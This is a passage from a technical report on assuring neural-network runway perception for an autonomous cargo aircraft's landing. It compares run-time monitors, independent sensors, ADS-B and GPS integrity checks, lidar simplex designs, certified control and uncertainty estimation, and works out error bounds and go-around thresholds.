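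Unlike a monitor with a fixed threshold, an adaptive monitor has to identify the current situation. Existing sensors may be enough in particular cases, but in general this raises the same perception problem the monitor is meant to address, so the designers have to assure the monitor's perception too. On the cargo aircraft, for example, they might want a looser threshold whenever the taxiway is empty. If the monitor used a camera to check for other aircraft, they would need evidence that the camera system never misses one.

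The worst-case substitution would not work for the offset. Assuming a road is slippery is cautious, but assuming an aircraft is to the left or to the right is not. A controller that wrongly assumed the aircraft was far to the left would steer right, possibly off the runway. The only safe response to an untrustworthy offset is to stop using it and go around.

Designers sometimes try to avoid this circular dependence by checking whether the network is operating in familiar conditions. Fenn and colleagues observe that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned, and that it may be impossible to define completely the conditions in which a perception function should work. They describe a more promising variant that uses a separate sensor to measure a condition already known to degrade the network, such as low visibility. This can add confidence if developers understand the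 relevant conditions as rigorously as the monitor requires. But a visibility sensor would not detect fresh asphalt, so it cannot replace a measurement of the offset.

### The case for sharing a model of the world

Some researchers think giving a monitor its own sensors is usually the wrong approach. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) distinguishes *independent monitors*, which use their own sensing, from *integrated monitors*, which check the primary system's plans several steps ahead. An integrated monitor for a self-driving car needs nearly as much information about lanes, vehicles and pedestrians as the car's primary system does.

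If conventional software could accurately provide the detail the monitor needs, the primary system could use that software too and would not need machine learning. If the conventional software were less accurate, the monitor would raise false alarms. Using machine learning in the monitor would bring back the original assurance problem, and this second learned system would probably receive less development and validation, making it "less capable and less trustworthy" than the first.

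Jha and colleagues therefore want the monitor to use much the same sensors and software as the primary system, and want developers to concentrate on assuring the *world model*, the system's internal description of its surroundings. The system uses this model to predict what the sensors will report next, instead of building it afresh from each image. A small difference between prediction and report leads to a small correction, while a large one, called a *surprise*, goes to a second, slower level of processing that decides whether a sensor has failed, the interpretation of its data is wrong or the world has changed.

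This improves the handling of momentary mistakes. If the network on the cargo aircraft briefly mistakes the taxiway for the runway, its output won't match the position the model predicts from the previous images and the aircraft's motion, and the mismatch is a surprise. The system can then ignore the camera for a few images or rely on other sensors. Jha and colleagues compare the method to a Kalman filter, a standard technique that weighs predictions against measurements according to their expected accuracy.

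The steady 12 m error produces no surprise because the model puts the aircraft on the centreline and predicts an offset of zero, which matches the network's output. Comparing raw pixels with a detailed, surveyed picture of the airport might expose the mistake. But Jha and colleagues expect the comparison to work best at about the level of detected objects, and data at that level already contain the network's interpretation.

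They acknowledge this weakness. They call such faults *systemic*, and their examples are a system blind to red cars and a sensor that places everything ten feet too far left. Small prediction errors indicate a safe model only if developers have first excluded systemic faults. They propose doing so in simulation, and suggest that a few million miles of representative driving could give reasonable assurance. This would be easier than testing for every rare failure because it would look only for persistent distortions.

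For a landing network, the simulation would have to include the resurfaced runway or misleading taxiway that causes the persistent error. The assured-data claim needs this as part of its evidence anyway. The model-centred approach reduces the number of failures that development testing must rule out, but the 12 m error is still one of them. The paper is purely conceptual and has no case study to show how many systemic faults such testing would find. Fenn and colleagues left assessing the approach for aviation to future work.

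*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) extends the idea by presenting prediction as a complement to monitors where no single sensor performs well enough. If only the front-facing cameras disagree with the model, the likely cause is a sensor error, whereas disagreement from many sensors suggests that the world has changed. This reasoning, too, helps the cargo aircraft only if it has an independent source, meaning at least one sensor that locates the runway without the camera.

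*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) presents itself as a complement to the work of Jha and colleagues, and adds ambiguity and novelty to surprise as reasons for closer examination. An image with two parallel strips of pavement is ambiguous even when it matches the prediction, so checking for ambiguity could catch some steady errors. The system would still have to recognise the ambiguity from the same image.

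Rushby's later paper with Robin Bloomfield, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), puts more weight on independent protection. They accept that engineers can build a highly assured guard that checks actions against the primary system's world model, but conclude that this does not give full assurance because the guard inherits the model's errors. Developers must either assure that model or base the guard on a different, assured one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse assured guards for the near term and treat prediction-based perception as a possible long-term solution.

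Bloomfield and Rushby give automatic emergency braking as an example of a simple guard. It needs only a sensor such as radar and a model of how the vehicle moves, and engineers can assure it for a narrow set of conditions. However, it may brake harshly or unnecessarily. To reduce those interventions, they suggest adding a learned safety system between the primary system and the emergency guard. Developers would have to prove only that this middle layer reduces demands on the guard, not that it ensures safety.

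*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) recommends treating learned components as untrusted black boxes with external checks. It concedes that a guard may itself need machine learning, since perception is difficult without it, and says the guard should then differ from the main system. The same authors caution elsewhere that it is hard to show how much such diversity helps in a particular case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that perception errors carry over into richer world models, which developers should not treat as unquestionable ground truth.

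The disagreement is narrower for a landing aircraft than for a car. Jha and colleagues endorse independent monitors for "last second" protection and for checking that a system is operating in its approved conditions, because monitors with such limited tasks can use conventional software. The offset monitor's task is similarly limited, since it measures one distance from a runway whose surveyed position is known and does not need to classify anything in the scene. By their distinction, it is a good candidate for independent sensing.

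Their question about why the primary system could not use the monitor's software is harder to dismiss. A source that is always accurate to within 1.5 m might also be good enough to steer the aircraft. The applicant needs a reason to keep the network, for example that the source's readings fluctuate too much for smooth steering even though their error stays within the limit. Without such a reason, it would be simpler to land using the independent source instead of the network.

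## Validating the network's output with an independent source

F3269 allows the network's offset to become assured data if the input manager validates it against an independent source. The input manager passes the offset to the safety monitor if the two agree and rejects it otherwise. The rules for ADS-B position reports already work this way.

### ADS-B reports and the second sensor

An uncrewed aircraft's detect-and-avoid system uses the positions other aircraft broadcast through ADS-B to warn of traffic and, in some designs, to steer away from it.

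Torens and colleagues quote a 2017 white paper for the FAA's position that whether a report needs validation depends on how the system uses it. The system may issue a caution based on an unvalidated report, but a second sensor must confirm the report before the system issues a warning, gives guidance for regaining a safe distance or manoeuvres automatically.

The second sensor is *active surveillance*. The aircraft interrogates the other aircraft's transponder, measures the distance from the time the reply takes, and estimates the direction with its antenna. DO-365B, the RTCA standard for detect-and-avoid systems, sets these limits for the comparison:

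| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Differs by less than 0.25 nautical miles (463 m) |
| Bearing | Differs by less than 45 degrees, for traffic more than 1 nautical mile away |
| Altitude | Differs by less than 200 feet |
| Time of the two measurements | No more than 250 ms apart |
| Repetition | Every 10 seconds |

An error budget in the same standard shows how much two healthy sensors might disagree about distance. It allows 185 m for each aircraft's position error, 69 m for the second sensor, 77 m and 185 m for delays, and 145 m for other processing. The standard combines these as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 367 m, or about 0.2 nautical miles. Adding them directly would give 846 m, well over the limit. The budget is therefore statistical, and its position errors are 95 per cent figures. The cargo aircraft's trigger threshold needs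 a stricter error limit that holds on every approach.

The other two comparisons, of bearing and altitude, are weaker. At 5 nautical miles, a bearing difference of 45 degrees puts the two positions almost 4 nautical miles apart. The altitude in the transponder's reply also comes from the other aircraft's own altimeter, so a fault there would usually corrupt both values and the comparison would miss it. These comparisons are adequate for avoiding traffic by a wide margin but too loose for landing on a runway 24 m wide.

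Torens and colleagues trace the ten-second interval between checks to the standard for TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, and to an assumed closing speed of up to 600 knots. At that speed, the two aircraft get about 3 km closer between checks. Until the next check, the system treats the broadcast as correct because it was correct at the last one.

### An architecture with no separate recovery function

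Torens and colleagues use an F3269 architecture for this validation. They treat the complex function, the software that issues traffic alerts and avoidance manoeuvres, as an untrusted black box. An input manager checks that ADS-B values are within range, fresh and changing plausibly. The safety monitor then compares these values with active surveillance and controls which of the complex function's outputs may reach the pilot or the flight controls. The decisive comparison is in the monitor instead of the input manager, but the effect is the same.

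The design has no separate recovery function. If validation fails, the RTA switch (called a scope selector in the paper) blocks some of the output. It can suppress warnings or cautions, or allow only vertical or only horizontal manoeuvres. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the system supplements a pilot flying in good visibility, so it can be switched off safely. The paper suggests the same pattern for any complex function that can fail safely.

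This departs from F3269, which calls for an assured recovery function, and Torens and colleagues describe their architecture as modified. It would not work for the cargo aircraft, because blocking the steering command on final approach would leave the aircraft with no steering. The design therefore still needs a go-around function.

The team wrote two of the DO-365B rules in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data, to generate the monitor's code. A compiler turns the specification into readable code and labels each part with the requirement it implements. However, the published specification for the bearing rule reads only the ADS-B position and the aircraft's own position. It calculates a bearing error from an assumed position error of 370 m and never uses the bearing from the second sensor. The example is meant to illustrate the language, but it shows that an assessor has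 to trace a monitor's inputs even when its code comes from a formal specification.

The same project took other RTLola monitors closer to service. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors for Volocopter aircraft, some derived from RTCA standards. The team ran them on recorded flights, in simulation and on the aircraft's hardware, but flight-tested only some, on the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg. The team kept the same specifications at each stage and changed the software connecting them to each environment, so engineers did not have to validate the logic again each time.

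### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

GPS receivers have a similar problem with their inputs. A receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites, and one satellite with a faulty clock can corrupt the result. *Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM) detects such faults by using more satellites than the calculation needs. Brat and Pai regard RAIM as a form of run-time assurance.

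Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, set out the method. After scaling and linearising, the measurements are

*z* = *Hx* + *v* + *f*

where *x* is the receiver's position and clock error, *H* describes how the measurements depend on *x*, *v* is ordinary noise and *f* is any fault. The receiver finds the estimate *x̂* that fits the measurements best, then calculates the *residual*, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the part of the measurements that the estimate cannot explain. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the satellites disagree and the receiver rejects the set or looks for the faulty one.

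A wrong position can pass this test. If the fault equals *Hd* for some displacement *d*, the measurements are the same as if the receiver had moved by *d*, so the estimate shifts by *d* and the residual does not change. If every fault of this kind were possible, no finite error limit would hold.

RAIM avoids this problem by assuming a list of possible faults, such as the failure of any one satellite, and giving each a probability. From these it calculates a *protection level*, an error limit that holds with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault. The aircraft stops using the position if the protection level exceeds the *alert limit*, the largest error the operation can tolerate. The calculation depends on satellites mostly failing separately. It also sets aside part of the permitted risk for rare combinations of faults that RAIM does not check.

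Recent work applies the method to neural runway detection. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that marks known points of the runway, such as its corners, and estimates the uncertainty of each. Software then calculates the aircraft's position from these points and rejects sets of points that are inconsistent with each other. Bruvik and colleagues added protection levels for the aircraft's position and orientation, and examined how they vary with the distance to the runway, the number of points and the uncertainty of each point.

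Using more points makes the check better at catching a single misplaced corner. But all the points come from one network and one image, so they may not fail separately as satellites do. If the network displaced every point to match the view from 12 m to the side, the points would be consistent with each other, so the residual would stay small. The aircraft would need an independent source to detect the error.

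RAIM may be more useful to the cargo aircraft as a check on that source. If the aircraft calculates its offset from its satellite position and the surveyed position of the runway, the protection level gives a current limit on the error. F3269 requires the input manager to supply this quality information, which the network cannot provide. An ordinary GPS receiver would not achieve 1.5 m, so the aircraft would need one that receives corrections. The applicant's risk calculation would also have to include the small remaining chance that the error exceeds the protection level.

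### How accurate a validated offset is

Let *s* be the independent source's reading, *ε* its largest error and *t* the largest disagreement the input manager accepts. The error of a network estimate that passes the check is then at most

|*ŷ* − *y*| ≤ |*ŷ* − *s*| + |*s* − *y*| ≤ *t* + *ε*

The cargo aircraft's source has an *ε* of 1.5 m. Suppose the network is normally accurate to 0.5 m. On a good approach, the source could be 1.5 m too far to one side and the network 0.5 m too far to the other, a disagreement of 2 m. If *t* were less than 2 m, the input manager would reject some good estimates.

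The validated offset can therefore be wrong by as much as 3.5 m. The trigger threshold, which was 5 m for a monitor that reads the source directly, has to fall by the extra 2 m:

| Input to the safety monitor | Largest error | Trigger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent source | 1.5 m | 5 m |
| Average of the source and the validated offset | 2.5 m | 4 m |
| Validated offset | 3.5 m | 3 m |

The lower threshold would cause unnecessary go-arounds. The aircraft can drift 3 m from the centreline on an ordinary approach, and the network might then report 3.5 m, which is over the threshold. A monitor that reads the independent source directly would receive a value of at most 4.5 m and would not trigger a go-around.

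This result holds for every choice of *t*. Even if the input manager required perfect agreement, the limit would still be *ε*, because the network's output could contain the same error as the source at that moment. A safety monitor can use only the accuracy that the applicant can guarantee, even though the network may well be more accurate than the source on most approaches. An applicant who succeeded with the assured-data claim in this way would therefore give the monitor a worse input than the one it already had.

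Comparing the network with the source is still worthwhile because it reveals a network fault before the aircraft has strayed far. In the earlier example, the network's error grows by 0.2 m every second and the aircraft drifts off the centreline at the same rate. A monitor that reads only the source is certain to trigger by the time the aircraft is 6.5 m off, after 32.5 s. The disagreement between network and source is certain to exceed 2 m once the network's error passes 3.5 m, after 17.5 s. If a failed comparison triggers the go-around, the aircraft leaves the approach 15 s earlier and 3 m closer to the centreline.

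### Where the network's estimate still helps

The network is most useful for steering, where the controller may use unassured data. Successive readings from the independent source could differ by up to 3 m while the aircraft flies straight, so the network's smaller normal error allows smoother steering.

The network could also fill gaps between the source's readings. If the source updates once a second, an aircraft drifting at 2 m/s can move 2 m before the next reading, so the monitor's threshold has to fall from 5 m to 3 m, the same as for the validated offset. For longer gaps, the validated offset seems to be the better input, as long as its error does not grow between checks.

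The cargo aircraft already has assured inertial sensors for its go-around. The monitor can take the independent source's last reading and add the sideways motion measured since then. If the inertial velocity is wrong by at most 0.02 m/s, the largest error after *T* seconds is 1.5 + 0.02*T* metres. The monitor can also use these sensors to check the network's estimate for changes that do not match the aircraft's motion, but an error growing at up to 0.04 m/s could go undetected. The validated offset is then accurate only to 3.5 + 0.04*T* metres, and the network's normal jitter would add to this error.

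| Time since the last valid comparison | Threshold using the source's last reading and inertial motion | Threshold using the validated offset and an inertial check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 m | 3 m |
| 10 s | 4.8 m | 2.6 m |
| 30 s | 4.4 m | 1.8 m |
| 60 s | 3.8 m | 0.6 m |

The inertial method is better in every row of the table. The network can help the monitor during a gap between checks only if the aircraft has no good inertial sensors. But without those sensors, nothing limits the network's error after the last check, and the network could lock on to the taxiway in the next image.

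### How long a validation lasts

An applicant might still ask to rely on the network for a short *holding time* after each successful comparison, similar to the ten seconds allowed by the ADS-B rules. The applicant would argue that the network was right at the last comparison and is unlikely to fail before the next one. This is easier to accept than a claim that the network is right throughout the approach, because the comparison has already ruled out an error present from the start.

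Relying on the network during a gap in the independent source still requires a claim about how often the network begins to fail, and Fenn and colleagues found no accepted way to determine such rates. The failure and the gap may not be independent either. A heavy shower could interrupt the independent source and blur the camera's view at the same time, so the network might be least reliable when the monitor depends on it.

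The ten-second holding time from DO-365B would be far too long for a landing. An aircraft drifting at 2 m/s moves 20 m in that time, twice the distance to its predefined bound. The designers should derive the holding time from their own threshold calculation. If they can spare 1 m of the threshold and have no trustworthy data to use during the hold, it can last half a second at that drift speed.

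The input manager should send the monitor the age of the last successful comparison, and the monitor should order a go-around when that age exceeds the holding time. Only another successful comparison should reset the age. If a new network estimate could reset it, the network's output could stay validated indefinitely without another check. The holding time also has to expire while a go-around is still possible, so it may need to shrink to zero near touchdown. It covers a missed reading or two, but if the source reports that it has failed, the monitor should order the go-around at once.

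### Checking a neural detector with lidar

Road-vehicle researchers have built and tested systems that check a network's output with simpler sensing. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses a network's failure to detect an obstacle. One of its co-authors, Lui Sha, helped devise the simplex architecture.

The car uses *lidar*, which measures distances with laser pulses. A conventional algorithm compares neighbouring laser returns and looks for an abrupt change of slope, which marks where the road ends and an obstacle begins. The algorithm does not identify the obstacle, because the car can avoid it without knowing what it is. The car brakes if the lidar detects an obstacle that the network missed and that the car might hit.

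Because the algorithm is simple geometry, the team could work out the smallest obstacle it will always detect at each distance. That gives a distance *D* in which the car must be able to stop. With a deceleration *a* and a processing delay *L*, the highest safe speed is

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

For the simulated car and an obstacle 0.75 m high, the calculated speed limit is 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is only 21 m, although the lidar's range is 100 m. The calculation assumes a delay of 0.01 s, but the slowest measured times for detecting obstacles and handling faults add up to about 0.048 s. With that delay, the limit would be about 17.4 m/s.

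The team tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The automatic evaluation counted 7,402 as detected. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had found all of them. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and ten to the algorithm splitting one vehicle in two. They then ran 2,400 simulations, a third of them with a deliberately blinded network. Below the speed limit, the outcomes with a blinded network matched those of a car that braked from the first moment.

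The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, in air clear enough for the lidar. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a lidar with a 100 m range would reach 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog. The speed limit has to fall accordingly, and the car needs a signal that the air is no longer clear.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao et al., 2023) adapts the design to an air taxi descending vertically onto a pad. The lidar points downwards, and the safe response is to stop and hover instead of braking. The car's system treats an obstacle as a line on the road, but the air taxi needs a two-dimensional outline because it also moves vertically. The software detects obstacles on the pad by comparing the measured distance with the distance expected from the aircraft's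 altitude and the pad's known altitude.

The car's system assumes a fixed braking ability, while the air taxi continually updates its estimate of how hard it can decelerate, so it can descend faster when conditions are good. The team did not build or test the neural part, so the work shows how the check could function in flight but not how well it would catch a real network's mistakes.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot use either response, because it cannot stop in the air and, at an approach speed of 60 m/s, it covers the lidar's 100 m in less than two seconds. The check can reveal a vehicle standing on the runway, but it provides little information about the centreline because it searches for abrupt changes of slope and the runway surface is almost level with the ground around it. The cargo aircraft's designers can still reuse the method of establishing what a simple sensor can guarantee under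 stated conditions, then calculating the operating limit from that guarantee.

### Letting the complex function supply the evidence

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) doubt that a car's monitor can do its own perception. They want a monitor that engineers can verify, intervenes only when necessary and catches danger in a wide range of conditions, but they argue that conventional designs cannot meet all three requirements. In falling snow, for example, a simple lidar monitor either brakes for snowflakes or risks ignoring a motorcycle, and software that can tell them apart is probably too complex to verify.

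Their alternative relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main controller, which may contain neural networks, assembles a *certificate* containing its proposed action and selected sensor readings that show the action is safe. The controller can choose which readings to include but cannot alter them, because each sensor signs its readings cryptographically.

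To drive ahead in snow, the controller removes the lidar points it attributes to snowflakes and submits the rest to the monitor as a certificate. The monitor checks that every remaining point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that no gap between them is too large. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its points, the missing points leave a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller. The team proved the monitor's code correct by hand.

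Trials of the system on a one-tenth-scale car used confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted a clear path through the confetti and rejected certificates that left out the cables. These trials did not include the signatures, although separate timing tests suggested that signing and checking 100 points would take about 1.4 ms.

A second certificate covers lane markings. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that they match bright edges in the camera image. The monitor caught several wrong lines on recorded drives with openpilot, a neural driver-assistance system. It also rejected certificates when paint had faded or other cars hid the markings. Jackson and colleagues consider this certificate less trustworthy than the lidar one because lane markings are a convention rather than a physical fact like an obstacle.

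Adding lidar to the lane check caught an error that looked correct in the camera image. The team raised one strip of tape above the floor so that it still looked like a lane line from the car. The lidar showed it was not on the ground, so the monitor rejected it. But the controller also supplied the ground's position, without evidence that it was correct, so that calculation still had to be trusted.

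In a separate test of the signed lane check, the monitor rejected any image more than 0.8 s old and stopped the car if no certificate arrived within that time. An aircraft drifting at 2 m/s would move 1.6 m in 0.8 s, so the cargo aircraft's designers would have to subtract that distance from the trigger threshold or choose a shorter time limit.

A certificate for landing might contain signed lidar returns from the lights along both runway edges. The monitor would check that the two rows are 24 m apart and use them to calculate the aircraft's offset. This check would reject a narrower taxiway but accept one as wide as the runway, because the signature proves only that the readings are genuine. In the snow example, the controller has to account for the whole lane, so it cannot hide an obstacle by leaving it out. During landing, however, it could submit genuine readings from the wrong strip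 of pavement. To rule this out, the monitor would need the aircraft's approximate position from a source that does not depend on the network.

That source could be much less accurate than 1.5 m, since it only has to distinguish the runway from the taxiway. Satellite navigation with an error of 10 m would be enough if the two centrelines were 100 m apart, and the lidar returns would then supply the precise offset. The lidar would have to detect the lights early enough for a go-around, which the sensors on these cars could not do. False rejections would also do more harm than they do on the road. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that stopping for a badly prepared certificate is harder to justify when the intervention is itself risky, as a go-around close to the ground can be.

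## Using monitors that read the same images

Suppose the cargo aircraft's satellite navigation is accurate only to 10 m. That is enough to distinguish the runway from a taxiway 100 m away, but not to enforce the 10 m bound, because the trigger threshold would be 10 − 3.5 − 10 = −3.5 m and the monitor would have to abort every approach. Comparing the network's estimate *ŷ* with this position doesn't help much either. The input manager would have to accept disagreements of up to 10.5 m, so an estimate that passed could be wrong by as much as 20.5 m, and the steady +12 m error could go undetected.

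The applicant could have the monitor read the camera images. These give it more information than *ŷ* alone, because a good approach and a bad one can produce the same estimate from visibly different images. The monitor needs software that detects the difference and that developers can assure. Engineers have tried measuring how unfamiliar an image is, having the network predict its own uncertainty, checking detected runway points against the runway's known shape, and finding the runway with conventional software.

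### Detecting unfamiliar images

A network is most reliable on images like those in its training set, so some monitors detect unfamiliar images. The simplest reduce each image to a few numbers, such as its average brightness. Developers record how often each value occurs in the training set, and in flight the monitor raises an alarm if the current image's value was rare or absent there. More elaborate detectors compare the network's internal activation patterns with those from training.

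*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests of simple image checks on a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched images of the landing site for people, and the drone had to abort its landing if there were any. The monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of disorder). It used fixed limits to reject very dark or blurred images, and compared the same properties with their distribution in the training set. The team also defined the flight conditions the network was designed for: a height of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s and a camera tilt within 10 degrees. Height matters because a person covers fewer pixels when the drone is higher.

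The team used puppets in place of people and flew in daylight and good weather over one airfield. It set the limits from its training data and engineering judgement, so it knew the test conditions in advance. Torens and colleagues conclude that this monitoring can support both performance and safety. However, if the network overlooks a person in a clear image, the brightness and entropy are still normal, so the monitor would not catch the error. A drone choosing an emergency landing site could overlook a person in the same way and kill them.

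On the cargo aircraft, such a detector could catch darkness, heavy blur or a badly soiled lens. It would probably not flag a taxiway edge in ordinary sunshine. Developers could write the brightness calculation to DAL A, because its requirements are simple. But the monitor also relies on the network being accurate whenever the brightness is within limits, and verifying the code does not show that it is.

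### Limits found by simulation

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), NASA researchers He and Schumann tried to find out where such limits should lie. They studied a network that uses a camera on the right wing to steer an aircraft along a runway on the ground. Their analysis tool ran the whole system in a flight simulator, at about three minutes per run, and used the results to choose further test cases, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

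The designers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m. It did well until about 2 p.m., when the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway ahead and the system effectively stopped working. The researchers also blocked parts of the image to imitate dirt on the lens. One network performed well overall but failed when the dirt covered critical places, while a second was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt.

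He and Schumann turned these findings into rules for a run-time monitor. The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., and the image must not be too dark, too bright or too blurred. The network's output must not freeze or jump around. If dirt appears in a critical place, the monitor switches from the first network to the second.

The time limit is easy to assure because it needs only a clock. But the position of a shadow also depends on the season, the latitude and the runway's direction, so a limit from one simulated runway might be wrong at another. In the 2023 version of their paper, He and Schumann propose measuring blur with "simple and trustworthy code", which is plausible, but the limit on blur also comes from the simulator.

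The 2023 version also gives an example rule in which blur must persist for ten seconds before the monitor changes networks. That delay might suit a slow taxiing aircraft, but the cargo aircraft, drifting at 2 m/s, would go from the centreline to its predefined bound in five seconds.

He and Schumann consider the newly selected network safe because the monitor has checked the conditions for using it. Under F3269, a second unassured network cannot serve as the recovery function. Some of their switching rules also depend on the offset that the network itself outputs, so the rules could select the wrong network if that offset is wrong.

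### The network's predicted uncertainty

A network can also learn to predict how wrong it might be on each image. In an early aviation experiment, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, added a separate statistical model to do this for a taxiing network. The taxiing network had been trained on simulated images of clear weather at noon. They trained the statistical model on 600 examples to predict the network's error from the features it extracted from each image, with a range around each prediction.

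In clear and overcast noon conditions, which the model had seen in training, 68 per cent of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, as expected for a normal distribution. Only 91 per cent fell within two standard deviations, compared with an expected 95 per cent, so almost twice as many errors as expected fell outside that range. In the first 350 images of one sequence of about 1,200, the predicted range was unusually wide, but some errors still fell outside it.

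The model's uncertainty rose noticeably in simulated fog and evening light, neither of which it had been trained on. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that such a rise could indicate unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test an alarm based on it. They also warn that very different images can produce similar features. The model would then repeat the network's mistake, because those features are its only information about the image.

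Later work applied predicted uncertainty to real landings on a much larger scale. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, used more than a million images that aircraft cameras had taken on approach to several airports, by day, at night and at dusk and dawn. Airbus researchers led the work, which proceeds in these steps:

1. Developers take a network that already finds the four corners of a runway, and leave it unchanged.
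2. They add a branch that uses the network's internal features to predict an ellipse around each corner, showing how far the estimate might be off and in which direction.
3. They train the branch on the network's actual errors, then rescale the ellipses using separate images, so that a 95 per cent ellipse contains the true corner about 95 per cent of the time.
4. In flight, software can discard corners with very large ellipses. It calculates the aircraft's position from the rest and passes the position and its uncertainty to the navigation system.

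The predicted ellipses matched the actual errors well on test images from the same airports and conditions. The resulting estimate of uncertainty in the aircraft's position was less accurate, partly because small image errors have complicated effects at long range and partly because the calculation assumed a perfectly calibrated camera.

The team then tested the network on an approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport in natural fog, which differed from the training data. The network failed in several images, and the ellipses did not consistently grow when it did. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a navigation system would then give the camera too much weight. They recommend a separate mechanism to detect such conditions.

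A good average result can hide this problem. Suppose one test image in a thousand shows fog, and the ellipses are always wrong in fog but right 95 per cent of the time otherwise. The overall figure falls only to 94.9 per cent. A monitor needs the uncertainty estimate to be right on the current image, particularly when the network is failing.

Developers could not take this branch to DAL A because, like the network, it consists of learned weights and lacks low-level requirements. A large ellipse, like low confidence, could only justify an extra go-around.

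### Checking points against the runway's shape

The runway's dimensions do not depend on the network, so software can check whether the detected corners fit them. In the work by Valentin and colleagues, it first finds the aircraft position and orientation that best match the corners. It calculates where the corners should appear from there, divides each discrepancy by the network's predicted uncertainty, and adds up the squares:

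*q* = Σ (*r*ᵢ / *σ*ᵢ)²

Four corners give eight image coordinates. Estimating position and orientation uses six, which leaves two to check the fit. If the predicted uncertainties are right, *q* exceeds 23 on about one good image in 100,000. At ten images a second, a 60-second approach has 600 images, so a limit of 23 would abort about 0.6 per cent of good approaches if false alarms were independent from image to image.

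Valentin and colleagues trained and tested their networks on a public set of runway images, with 1,261 for validation. In one case, the network had put the far end of the runway 184 m too close, so they simulated this mistake on the other images by shifting the reference points by 184 m. The values of *q* for good and faulty cases were clearly separated, but the team had chosen the fault, which was large, and they reported no miss or false-alarm rate.

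The test also gave the network little opportunity to make the error that matters most for the cargo aircraft, choosing the wrong strip of pavement. The team first cropped each image to a small square around the correct runway, to stand in for a separate runway detector. If the network chose the wrong strip in service, the four corners could still form a valid runway shape. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot detect perfectly correlated errors.

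Assured height data would help with some of these cases. A strip half as long and half as wide as the runway, seen from 100 m up, looks the same as the runway seen from 200 m. The corners would fit, but the calculated height would be twice the true height, and the input manager could check it against air data. This check would not catch a taxiway with the same dimensions as the runway.

The check's tolerance also depends on the uncertainties the network predicts. If the network doubles them all, *q* falls to a quarter, so a faulty set that scored 40 would score 10 and pass. The designers should therefore set a fixed maximum uncertainty and require a go-around when the network exceeds it. Discarding uncertain corners can also weaken the check. If only three corners remain, calculating position and orientation uses all six coordinates and leaves no data for the check.

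The calculation itself is ordinary software that developers could build to DAL A. They would have to limit the number of steps in the search for the best fit and raise an alarm if the search fails. Testing against requirements would also catch errors like the one in the paper's printed algorithm, which rejects an image when the probability *density* of *q* is high. For four corners, the density is highest when the fit is perfect, so code that followed the algorithm would reject the best images. The accompanying text describes the correct test.

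### An error limit in metres

The monitor needs a bound on the offset error, which a pass or fail result does not provide. Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, assuming typical errors of one pixel. They did not use real images or a trained network.

With four corners, the method can allow for only one wrong corner at a time. At 2 km from the runway, the protection levels for sideways and vertical position were between 24 and 52 m, too large for a 10 m bound. When another source supplied the aircraft's orientation, the sideways protection level fell to about 2.5 m. The cargo aircraft's trigger threshold would then be 10 − 3.5 − 2.5 = 4 m, compared with 5 m for the independent source in the earlier design.

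That result assumes the orientation is exactly right. A heading error of 0.1 degree shifts a point 2 km ahead by about 3.5 m, so the designers would have to add an allowance for errors in the inertial system and the camera mount. The images could not confirm the heading accurately enough, because its protection level stayed above 4 degrees when the software had to calculate the heading from four corners.

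The assumed probabilities are a more serious problem. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner is wrong once in 10,000 images, independently of the others, but they note that nobody has measured this rate for neural networks. They allow a total risk of 10⁻⁵ that an error exceeds its limit undetected. They assign half of that risk to wrong corners, which means that up to 1.25 per cent of wrong corners may go undetected.

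If the corners fail independently, the chance that two or more are wrong in the same image is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is negligible next to the permitted 10⁻⁵. But a network that mistook a taxiway for the runway would get all four corners wrong together. If this happened once in 10,000 images, it would alone be ten times the permitted risk, and the check might not detect it. Using more points along the runway edges would tighten the limits and let the method handle two wrong points at once, but it would not solve the problem of mistaking a taxiway for the runway.

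### Finding the runway with conventional software

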